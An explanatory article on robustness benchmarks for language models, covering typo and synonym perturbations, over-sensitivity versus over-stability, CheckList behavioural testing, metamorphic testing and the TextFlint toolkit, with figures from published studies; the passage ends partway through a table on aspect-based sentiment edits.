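# Robustness benchmarks for language models: from typos and synonym swaps to tests of meaning and logic

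## What a robustness benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The usual way to grade a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write and respond to text, is to count how many questions it gets right. A robustness benchmark adds versions of each question with controlled changes to the wording, such as a typo, a synonym, a reworded sentence or a new condition, and compares the model's answers across the versions. The model's answer should change when the correct answer changes and stay the same otherwise.

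Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found no standard definition of robustness. They used a working definition that ranges from typos and paraphrase to fairness and resistance to malicious prompts. Tests that edit the wording of questions cover only part of that range.

### Why accuracy on a test set can overstate ability

In the classic procedure, researchers collect a dataset, hold part of it out, train a model on the rest and report accuracy on the held-out part. The model has never seen the held-out questions, so it can't have memorised them, but it can still have learned shortcuts, because the same people wrote both parts in the same way. Jia and Liang (2017) pointed out early, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, that a model can score well by learning a pattern that happens to predict most of the answers.

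SNLI, a well-known example, is a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the answer is "implies", in either the training or the test part. A program that rules out "implies" whenever "cat" appears therefore gains points on both parts, even if it cannot tell whether one sentence implies another. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call such regularities systematic gaps in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They give another example from a reading test called DROP, where "2" is the most frequent answer to questions that begin "How many".

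Current chat models learn mostly from web text rather than from the training split of one dataset, so this argument applies to them less directly. But Kumar and Mishra list the same kind of shortcut, such as treating "no" or "never" as a sign of contradiction, among the causes of failure in large models.

The other weakness of an ordinary test, which applies to every model, is that each question appears in only one wording, so the score measures accuracy on that wording alone. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM tool for editing test questions, lists twelve cases where a trivial edit turned a right answer into a wrong one on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. When asked "Which of these objects is opaque?", a model chose the brick wall, but it chose stained glass windows when some of the spaces were doubled. Tran picked these cases as illustrations,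 so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Over all 1,172 questions, the average drop in accuracy was modest, at 2.3 percentage points for realistic typos and about a third of a point for doubled spaces.

### Edits, labels and scores

A perturbation is a controlled edit to a test input. Take the sentence "If the alarm rings, the guard leaves", followed by the question "The alarm rings. Does the guard leave?" An edit to the sentence can work at several levels:

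| Level | Edited sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | If the alarm rings, the guard leaves. | yes |
| Character | If the alram rings, the guard leaves. | yes |
| Word | If the alarm sounds, the guard leaves. | yes |
| Sentence | The guard leaves whenever the alarm rings. | yes |
| Meaning | If the alarm rings, the guard stays. | no |
| Logical form | If the guard does not leave, the alarm does not ring. | yes |

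An edit is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, and meaning-changing if the correct answer changes or no longer exists. For example, swapping the two halves of the rule to get "If the guard leaves, the alarm rings" leaves the question without an answer, because the guard may or may not leave when the alarm rings. This edit is meaning-changing even though it looks like a smaller change than the one in the last row of the table.

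These definitions tie meaning to the answer, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of small prompt edits, also accepts changes in style or formality as long as the expected answer stays the same. The same edit can therefore be harmless for one question but change the answer to another. For example, a change of verb tense hardly matters when a program sorts questions by topic, but it matters a good deal when the program has to put events in order.

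An edit is valid if it did what its maker intended, so that the label still gives the correct answer as people read the edited item. Synonym swaps are well known for failing this test. For example, a thesaurus offers "competition" for "race", but that swap changes the meaning of "the whole race of human kind".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) asked 20 people to judge edited texts. Of the texts with mild edits (all the character-level ones, plus repeated words, wrong verb number and changed tense), 94% were understandable and kept their meaning. The riskier edits were deleting words, substituting synonyms, adding or removing negations, and shuffling word order. Of the texts with these edits, 39% still fitted their label, 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. The label changes were partly intended, since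 negation is supposed to change the meaning.

Before scoring any models, Moradi and Samwald checked the deletions, synonyms and negations by hand, spending about a minute on each item. They did not check the word-order edits, which include "What is the common most color eye?" The score of BERT, a language model from 2018, falls from 90.4 to 74.5 on shuffled questions, but some of that drop may be because the shuffling garbled the questions.

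Hand-checking is slow, and newer work often uses another language model instead. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts an edit as meaning-preserving only if it keeps the original numbers and answer and a model judge rates the meaning as unchanged. Tran also used a model judge, on edits of just six input texts. That judge rated "What is the capital of France" as equivalent to a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France". "Paris" doesn't seem to answer the rewritten question, so a model judge's approval is weaker evidence than the approval of a panel of readers.

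Two scores are common in this literature. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the edited ones. A flip is an item that the model answers correctly in the original and wrongly after the edit. The accuracy drop can be small even when there are many flips, because an edit sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by luck. If an edit breaks *b* answers and repairs *r* out of *n*, the accuracy drop is (*b* − *r*)/*n*, which is near zero when *b* and *r* are about equal.

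A small drop in accuracy can hide a larger number of changed answers. When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points on average, or about ten questions out of 1,172, but around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, about thirty right answers became wrong and about twenty wrong answers became right, for a net loss of about ten.

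In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a different measure, the share of answers that stay the same after the edit, whether right or wrong. A model that repeats its mistake therefore counts as robust. Many models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even without an edit. For this reason, the researchers left GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models out of their open-ended test.

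### Two opposite failures

A model can fail by changing its answer when it should not, or by keeping it when it should change. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both, using edits they labelled "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". For example, changing "How old are you" to "What's your age" should not affect the reply, but changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee" should, because the negation reverses the request.

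Niu and Bansal's main test program, which replied to technical-support messages, failed tests of both paraphrasing and negation. They scored it by how closely the technical verbs in its replies matched those in a human's reply to the original message. Paraphrasing the message should have left the score unchanged, but it fell from 5.94 to 4.25. Negating the message should have lowered the score, because the human's reply no longer fitted, but it stayed about the same, at 6.06. Even the starting score was very low, so the program was weak by any standard, but paraphrasing still changed its score far more than negation did.

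The two kinds of error are commonly called over-sensitivity and over-stability, but *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls them "fickle" and "obstinate". Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x and O(x) the correct answer, and suppose the model gets x right. An edited input x′ exposes a fickle error if O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x), and an obstinate error if O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x).

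A typo test can detect only the fickle error, in which a model changes its answer when it shouldn't. Every item has O(x′) = O(x) by design, so the model should never change its answer. The program that rules out "implies" whenever the text contains "cat" will give the same answer after most typos, and a program that gives the same answer to every question will never flip. Tests made of synonyms or doubled spaces have the same limitation.

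Training a model to tolerate synonym swaps can make it more likely to miss antonym swaps. Chen and colleagues trained two models on SNLI-type sentence pairs while randomly replacing words with near-synonyms, a standard way to make a model more robust. They then searched for synonym swaps that wrongly changed the model's answer and antonym swaps that wrongly left it unchanged. For BERT, the training reduced the success rate of the synonym search from 36% to 11% but raised that of the antonym search from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

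Their explanation is that the training method's measure of distance between sentences does not match how much their meanings differ. A sentence with the opposite meaning can be closer to the original than a paraphrase is, so a model that learns to ignore small distances learns to ignore both.

This trade-off depends on how the model is trained. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on both kinds of edit together, its two error rates dropped to about 34% and 26%, both lower than after ordinary training. Both models are tiny by present standards, and it's unclear how far the trade-off carries over to current ones. Still, the trade-off is a good reason not to treat a strong score on typos as a sign of understanding.

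Some tests therefore score the two failures separately. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has a subset for each, and its baseline models' performance fell considerably more on over-stability than on over-sensitivity. Gardner and colleagues tested for over-stability by taking test items from ten existing datasets and altering them slightly by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. Performance fell by up to 25%. They call each resulting group of items a contrast set, and count it as passed only if the model gets every item right. Later benchmarks apply the same rule to reformulations of one question. Family consistency is the share of questions for which the model answers the original and every reformulation correctly.

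Gardner and colleagues wanted people to write these edits because a program that can reliably change an item's correct answer must, in most cases, already be able to do the task. A program can add typos without that ability, which probably helps explain why typo tests are so much more common. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can show that a model fails but cannot confirm that it succeeds, since nobody can write every nearby variant. The same limit applies to edits that preserve meaning.

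In later benchmarks, a test is called an invariance test if the model's answer should stay the same after an edit that preserves meaning, and a directional test if an edit should change the answer in a stated way.

### What "semantic integrity" means

Getting both directions right has no settled name. Authors use "semantic integrity" for different things. Huang and colleagues apply it to the edit, so a typo or synonym maintains semantic integrity if the text still means what it did. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a software library for testing models. It uses the related term "semantic robustness" for how little a model's results change under typos and other small meaning-preserving edits, which covers only over-sensitivity.

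In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) use "Semantic Integrity" for the similarity of a model's answers to the same, unedited prompt. They give the model the prompt K times, convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the cosine similarity between each vector and their mean: SI = (1/K) Σ cos(eᵢ, ē), where eᵢ is the vector of answer i and ē is the mean. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores a perfect 1, and Lee and Park state explicitly that the score does not measure correctness.

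Here, semantic integrity means that a model gives the same answer when the meaning of the input is unchanged and a different answer when the meaning changes. Most benchmarks that test whether the answer changes also require the new answer to be correct.

### Before 2020

Two early robustness tests date from 2017, one on machine translation and one on reading comprehension. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more. One German-to-English system fell from 34.8 to 9.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. With misspellings that real people had made, it scored 14.0. A German speaker translated a scrambled passage without trouble. A few months earlier, Jia and Liang had kept the question unchanged and added a sentence to the end of the paragraph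 being read. For example, the answer to a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII is John Elway, but one program answered Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen programs the average score fell from 75 to 36. Part of that drop comes from the method, which tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging. This makes it an adversarial attack, a procedure that searches for an edit that makes a model fail. With one sentence picked at random, a leading program dropped from 80.0 to 46.9 instead of 34.2, while human readers dropped only from 92.6 to 89.2. The correct answer never changes in this test, yet Jia and Liang classed the fault as over-stability, because the programs treated a sentence about a different man and a different game as though it matched the question. An edit that preserves the answer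 can still expose over-stability, but only if it adds a decoy, which a typo does not.

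## CheckList: behavioural tests for language models

The two tests from 2017 each covered one weakness in one type of program. One scrambled letters in text to be translated, and the other added decoy sentences to reading comprehension passages. Developers had to work out for themselves what else might go wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general procedure called CheckList. It consists of a list of language skills, three types of test to try on each skill, and free software that generates test sentences in bulk.

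The CheckList paper tests models on three tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. In duplicate detection, it predicts whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In reading comprehension, it answers a question about a short passage.

### Origins in software testing

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code. They call this behavioural or black-box testing. It suits commercial language models because the companies that sell them rarely show customers the models' training data or internal structure.

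The most basic check of this sort is a unit test, which runs one small piece of a program on an input whose correct output the engineer already knows. But for some programs, nobody knows the correct output or finding it takes too much work, which testers call the oracle problem. To get around this, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* running the program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be.

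One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest in a large network, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from point c to point a must equal the distance from a to c. They planted a mistake in such a program, which gave a plausible distance of 34 from c to a. Running the program again with the ends swapped, and on parts of the route, exposed the mistake.

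The required relation between outputs can be something other than equality. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. Google passed this test, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule as Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)). If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs x₁ and x₂, then Rₒ must hold between the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂). For a paraphrase test, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂).

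### The matrix

A CheckList user makes a table with a row for each language skill, or capability, and a column for each type of test, then tries to fill in the cells. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities and adding others that matter for the task.

| Capability | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" | different questions |
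| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms) | becoming "more optimistic" and becoming "less pessimistic" | same question |
| Robustness | "no thanks" becomes "no thakns" | same sentiment |
| Named entities | a tweet about flying to Cuba now mentions Canada | same sentiment |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman." | neutral |
| Temporal order | eating "after 10pm" and eating "before 10pm" | different questions |
| Negation | "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral |
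| Coreference (who a pronoun refers to) | Victoria and Alex are friends, and "her mom" is an agent. Whose mom is it? | Victoria |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | same question |
| Logic | question A duplicates B, so does B duplicate A? | yes |

A minimum functionality test, like a unit test in software, is a set of simple items with known answers that all test one behaviour. For example, a sentiment model should classify "I like this seat" as positive. A model that gets many such sentences wrong lacks a basic ability, however well it scores on a benchmark.

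In an invariance test the prediction should stay the same, but Ribeiro and colleagues counted a sentiment model as failing an item only if its predicted label changed and the probability behind the label also moved by more than 0.1. For two of their models, they counted a text as neutral when the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. Suppose a typo moves that probability from 0.65 to 0.68. The label changes from neutral to positive, but the model passes because the probability moved by only 0.03. The model fails if the probability moves from 0.60 to 0.75, but passes if it moves from 0.70 to 0.95, because the label stays positive.

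A directional test makes an edit that should move the model's answer in a specified direction. For example, the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline, and the model fails if its score becomes more positive by over 0.1. A model whose score doesn't change passes, so a program that gave every text the same score would pass these tests and all the invariance tests, and fail only the minimum functionality tests. The directional tests for question pairs are stricter. If the tester takes two questions about the population of England and changes one of them to Turkey, the model has to answer "different".

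Invariance and directional tests compare the model's answers with each other, so they don't need labelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on unlabelled tweets to airlines.

### From a template to a failure rate

To test whether a sentiment model understands negation, a user might start with the sentence "I didn't love the food." One sentence is weak evidence, so the user replaces three parts of it with slots to make a template: "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}."

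Each slot then needs a list of words or phrases to fill it. Ribeiro and colleagues give "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software can suggest more using RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. When the user writes "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user keeps the first three as positive verbs and discards "regret" or saves it for a negative list.

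The software generates a sentence for every combination of entries. Two negations, two verbs and three things make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including "I can't say I like the service." All twelve should be negative, so the user sets one label for the whole batch. The failure rate is the share of sentences that the model labels wrongly. If a model labelled nine of the twelve positive or neutral, its failure rate would be 75%. Google's commercial service mislabelled 76.4% of the sentences in a test built from this template.

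The 76.4% failure rate depends on which phrases are in the lists, so it is not the chance that the service misreads a negation in real text. If a model handles "didn't" but not "can't say I", it fails half of the twelve sentences. Adding a third negation that it handles lowers the failure rate to a third, though the model has not changed. The sentences are also near-copies of each other, so two hundred of them are much weaker evidence than two hundred written separately. A rate close to 0% or 100% is still informative, because it means that the choice of words hardly mattered.

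### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training both on film reviews. The numbers below are failure rates in percent.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
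| Change a place name | invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Opinion changes over time | minimum functionality | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor" | minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

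The commercial services handled typos fairly well, with failure rates near 10%, but failed nearly 100% of the tests with a negation at the end of a sentence. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the typo test used real tweets and the 0.1 tolerance, while the negation test used template sentences and no tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to publish tests with high failure rates. But none of this could explain such a large gap, and the services did not have to recognise the negated sentence as positive, since "neutral" was also accepted.

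The standard test set of film reviews had not revealed the problem. About 18% of its reviews contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. Unlike the template sentences, a review usually contains several clues to its author's opinion besides the negation, so a model can often label it correctly without working out what the "not" applies to.

The question-pair results show the value of testing a capability on both questions that differ in meaning and questions that mean the same thing. Both models scored about 91% on the Quora benchmark, above human accuracy. RoBERTa made no errors on questions with different meanings, such as those about "a person who is not biased" and "a biased person". It failed 88.6% of the time on questions with the same meaning, such as those about "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A model that answers "different" whenever only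 one question contains "not" would produce this pattern. Someone who ran only the first test might have concluded that RoBERTa understood negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also reversed the order of the two questions. This shouldn't affect the answer, because if the first question duplicates the second, the second also duplicates the first. BERT still changed its answer on 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa on 2.2%. These rates are low, but the task requires no knowledge of the world or of grammar. It also follows that if question a duplicates both b and c, then b duplicates c. BERT violated this rule in 9.7% of cases and RoBERTa in 8.5%.

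In reading comprehension, a larger version of BERT failed every item like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" Its answers to another template reflected the stereotype that doctors are men. When the passage said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it named the woman only 3.2% of the time.

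All of these models are now obsolete, and their failure rates can't be used to judge current ones, but CheckList's choice of what to test has lasted. Of the seventeen sentiment tests that Ribeiro and colleagues report in detail, one adds typos, one adds random links and usernames, and four concern negation. CheckList therefore already covered meaning and logic in 2020, and later benchmarks gave them more emphasis. Its logic tests were limited, though. They mainly checked whether a model's answers agreed with each other, whereas later tests such as CRTBench pose one logical question in several equivalent forms. AdvGLUE, a benchmark otherwise made largely from attacks, also reused CheckList's items.

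### Whether it helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. This was a demanding case for CheckList, because the team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, and customers had been reporting errors for years. Without seeing the existing CheckList tests, the team thought of about thirty tests and had time to build about twenty. Some covered behaviour the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the implied complaint in "I wish it was good". The team found many errors it had not known about and planned to fix them.

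There was no comparison group, and the paper gives no count of the errors. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft, and the researchers helped program the tests. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the benefit came from CheckList and how much from five hours of concentrated attention with expert help.

The second study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing BERT on question pairs. A third of them got no guidance, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list plus the template software. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. These are the averages per person:

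| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement appears to have come from the list, which raised the average number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. Adding templates produced about forty times as many test cases but less than one extra bug on average, a difference well within the variation between individuals in groups of six. The testers rated the severity of their own bugs, which might have inflated the counts, but someone who had written no tests rated them again and reached nearly the same totals.

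### Limits

CheckList can find only the bugs its users think to test for. Its list of capabilities helps, but someone still has to think of testing a sentence like "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't". Ribeiro himself came to see this as a weakness. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, he and Lundberg write that existing methods either rely on "highly variable human creativity" and a lot of labour or catch only a narrow class of bugs. In their replacement, AdaTest, a large language model proposes tests and a person steers it. They report that it made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

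Template sentences are also short and tidy, and each usually tests one skill, while real sentences mix several. "I used to think the crew wasn't helpful" combines negation with a change over time, and a model might pass a test of each and still fail on the combination. *AutoTestForge* (2025), which describes a newer testing tool, says that CheckList has difficulty capturing these interactions and that designing its templates is complex.

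Editing real text avoids the tidiness of templates, but the expected result may again be wrong. One directional test adds a compliment such as "You are brilliant." to a tweet, and the model passes if its sentiment score does not fall. If the tweet complains about a cancelled flight, many readers would take the compliment as sarcasm, so a lower score would be reasonable.

As with contrast sets, passing a CheckList test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial services correctly labelled every sentence of the form "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. Passing means even less if developers have trained a model on the tests. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) warn that such a model may pick up shortcuts peculiar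 to the test suite, which would recreate the problem CheckList was meant to solve. The original tests have been public since 2020, so a new model's training data may well include them, and anyone using the method today would do better to write new ones.

### Use on newer models

CheckList's method is easier to apply to chat models than its scoring is. A chat model replies in words, so the tester often has no probability to compare with the 0.1 threshold and has to decide whether two replies give the same answer.

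*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) presents MMT4NL, which builds directly on CheckList. It uses the edit types from CheckList's invariance and directional tests, such as typos and synonyms, to test models that learn a task from instructions and examples in the prompt.

Cho and colleagues used metamorphic testing more widely. They searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic rules about language, collected 191, and implemented 36 of them in a program named LLMorph. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, covering sentiment, reading comprehension, inference between sentences, and relations between people or things named in a text. The models broke the rule being tested in 18% of tests, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%.

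A second paper on the program, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), gives an example from GPT-4o. The passage states that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. The model answered "unknown", but after the program added some spaces it answered "cirque". Going by the passage alone, "unknown" is right, though a geologist might prefer "cirque", since glaciers do carve them. The test can detect an error without establishing which answer is right, because the two can't both be right for what is in effect the same question.

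However, many of the recorded failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of them and judged 62% to be real. The most common cause of a false alarm was a bad edit, such as a "misspelling" that turned the capital of Chile into the "apitpul" of Chile, which even a careful reader might not decipher. In other cases, the software counted two replies as different when they meant the same thing in different words. If 62% held across all the tests, the true failure rate would be about 11% rather than 18%. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled equally from every combination of model, task and rule, rather than in proportion to the number of failures in each.

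Some failures were also partly due to chance. Cho and colleagues repeated about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. The researchers don't regard this as a major concern, but it means a single run can't establish that a given edit reliably breaks a given answer.

Since their datasets had labels, they could also measure what metamorphic tests miss. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answers satisfied the expected relation but its original answer was wrong, an error that can't be detected without labels. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests running metamorphic tests whenever a model or prompt changes and checking whether the failure rate changes. This seems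 sensible, because a steady share of false alarms matters less when comparing a system with its earlier version.

Whether an edit suits an invariance test can depend on the form of the model's answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, illustrates an invariance test by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". This works if the only possible answers are positive, neutral and negative. If the model gives a score, the score should rise, so the edit belongs in a directional test.

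Scoring is a larger problem for open-ended reasoning. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two versions each of Qwen3, gpt-oss and Hermes 4, on 19 science and mathematics problems, each worded in several ways. They measured how similar each solution was to a reference solution, and called a response stable if rewording the problem changed this similarity by less than 0.05. The smaller Qwen3 model was the most stable, with 79.6% of its responses stable, against 50.7% for the smaller Hermes model. They conclude that size does not predict robustness, but the evidence is slight, because 19 problems are very few and a similarity score can change when a model explains the same correct answer in different words. The smaller Qwen3 model's solutions were also less similar to the reference than those of either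 Hermes model, so some of its stability may come from giving consistently poor solutions.

False alarms remain a problem with newer systems. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) used reworded prompts to check safety claims in the published documentation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them.

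## TextFlint: automated text changes for twelve language tasks

CheckList's users have to think up their own tests. TextFlint, a free toolkit that a team at Fudan University released in 2021, reduces that work by supplying ready-made edits. The user brings a dataset with known answers, and the software edits the questions, runs the model on both versions and writes a report. It works in English and Chinese and covers twelve tasks, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and finding the names in a text. The team described it at length in a report by Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), *TextFlint*, and more briefly in a conference paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), *TextFlint*.

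Nobody reads most of the edited questions, so the results depend on an assumption built into each edit about how it affects the correct answer.

### From dataset to report

TextFlint needs a dataset, a model and a configuration file that names the task and lists the edits. One example file specifies simulated scanning errors and, as a separate test, an added adverb followed by a swapped name. The user also writes a little code so the software can send text to the model and read its answers.

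The software then produces test data using transformations and attack recipes. A transformation edits each item by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model, so testers can give every model the same edited items. An attack recipe instead uses the model's prediction scores to search for an edit that makes the model fail. TextFlint includes 16 attack recipes, built on an earlier tool named TextAttack.

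The software can also select part of a dataset, which the team calls a subpopulation, without changing the text. The selection can be based on length, fluency as scored by a language model, the presence of certain phrases, or gender. Gui and colleagues did this with MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. Eight models averaged 88.14% on the shortest fifth of the pairs and 85.29% on the longest. Fluency made almost no difference. The models did better on pairs with a negation (88.33%) than on pairs with a question (85.36%).

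The items in a subpopulation are unedited, so their original labels still apply, but they may differ from the other items in several ways. Gui and colleagues conclude that the models handle negation better than questions. However, the models may just be treating negation words as a sign of contradiction. When TextFlint created contradictions with antonyms instead, the average for the same eight models fell from 88.58% to 65.25%.

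Finally, the software scores the quality of the edited text and reports the model's results before and after each edit. In one report, BERT did much worse at finding names in text with misspellings or scanning errors. Wang and colleagues suggest running a spelling corrector first.

### General and task-specific edits

Twenty of the edits are general and suit most tasks. They include typos, synonyms, changes of tense and contractions such as "won't" for "will not". The other 60 are each designed for a particular task. The team sorted the edits by branch of linguistics, as in these examples, where NLP stands for natural language processing:

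| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | the form of a word | "Ireland" becomes "Irland" |
| Paradigmatic relations | one word for another of the same kind | "He loves NLP" becomes "He likes NLP" |
| Syntax | the structure of the sentence | "He loves NLP" becomes "He, who was born in China, loves NLP" |
| Pragmatics | how people use language in context | "I love NLP" becomes a Twitter post with "@Smith" and a link |

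A few more edits target the models' own tendencies. One paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back.

The grouping helps a developer see which part of language gives a model trouble, but it doesn't show whether an edit changes the correct answer. Synonym and antonym swaps, for example, are in the same group. An edit's effect on the answer also depends on the task. Changing "John lives in Ireland" to "John doesn't live in Ireland" reverses the meaning, but a program that looks for place names should still find Ireland. Another edit turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". Gui and colleagues use this edit only for the task of labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on, where it is harmless because "imponderable" is still a noun in that sentence.

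The TextFlint paper argues that general edits tend to miss weaknesses specific to a task. On MultiNLI, swapping in synonyms lowered the average accuracy of eight models from 87.15% to 80.66%, while changing the numbers in a sentence lowered it from 86.00% to 50.60%. Ten name-finding programs were also scored on F1, which combines the share of names a program finds with the share of its finds that are right. Their F1 fell from 91.81 to 82.69 when the names contained typos, and from 91.06 to 65.10 when abbreviations were written out in full, such as "University of Science and Technology of China" for "USTC".

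TextFlint can also apply several edits to the same text, which gives thousands of combinations. One name-finding program, TENER, lost 45.56 points when unfamiliar names and misspellings were combined, slightly less than the 46.71 points it lost to the two separately (35.68 and 11.03). Gui and colleagues report that the combined loss was larger than the sum, but in that comparison they give TENER's loss from unfamiliar names as 20.18 points, a figure that belongs to a different program. The 35.68 comes from elsewhere in the same paper. Across all ten programs, the average loss was 32.24 points for the combination, 26.74 for unfamiliar names and 13.55 for misspellings. Combining edits makes the test harder, but these results don't show that the edits reinforce each other.

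### What the validators measure

TextFlint has five automatic checks on edited text, which the team calls validators. Each has a blind spot:

| Validator | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how surprising GPT-2, a language model from 2019, finds the text | a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning |
| Word replacement ratio | the share of words that differ from the original | one word that reverses the answer |
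| Edit distance | how many small changes turn one text into the other | "Tasty" is one letter from "Nasty" but two from "Tatsy" |
| Semantic similarity | how close two sentences are as vectors | opposites, and swaps such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" |
| BLEU | how many words and phrases the two texts share | an added "not" |

The validators can catch unreadable text, but none of them checks the label, and some give higher scores to edits that stay close to the original wording. A good paraphrase can therefore score worse than a negation that reverses the answer. The similarity score is meant to avoid this by comparing meanings, but Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in a measure of distance between sentences. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, add that such scores may miss structural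 changes in meaning, such as an altered comparison or a lost causal link.

### The burger and the fries

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model judges a reviewer's opinion of one particular thing, the target. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, devised three edits for this task, which TextFlint adopted. Suppose that the target is the burgers:

| Edit | Review | Opinion of the burgers |
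|---|---|---|
| (original) | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | positive |
| Typos | Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries. | positive |
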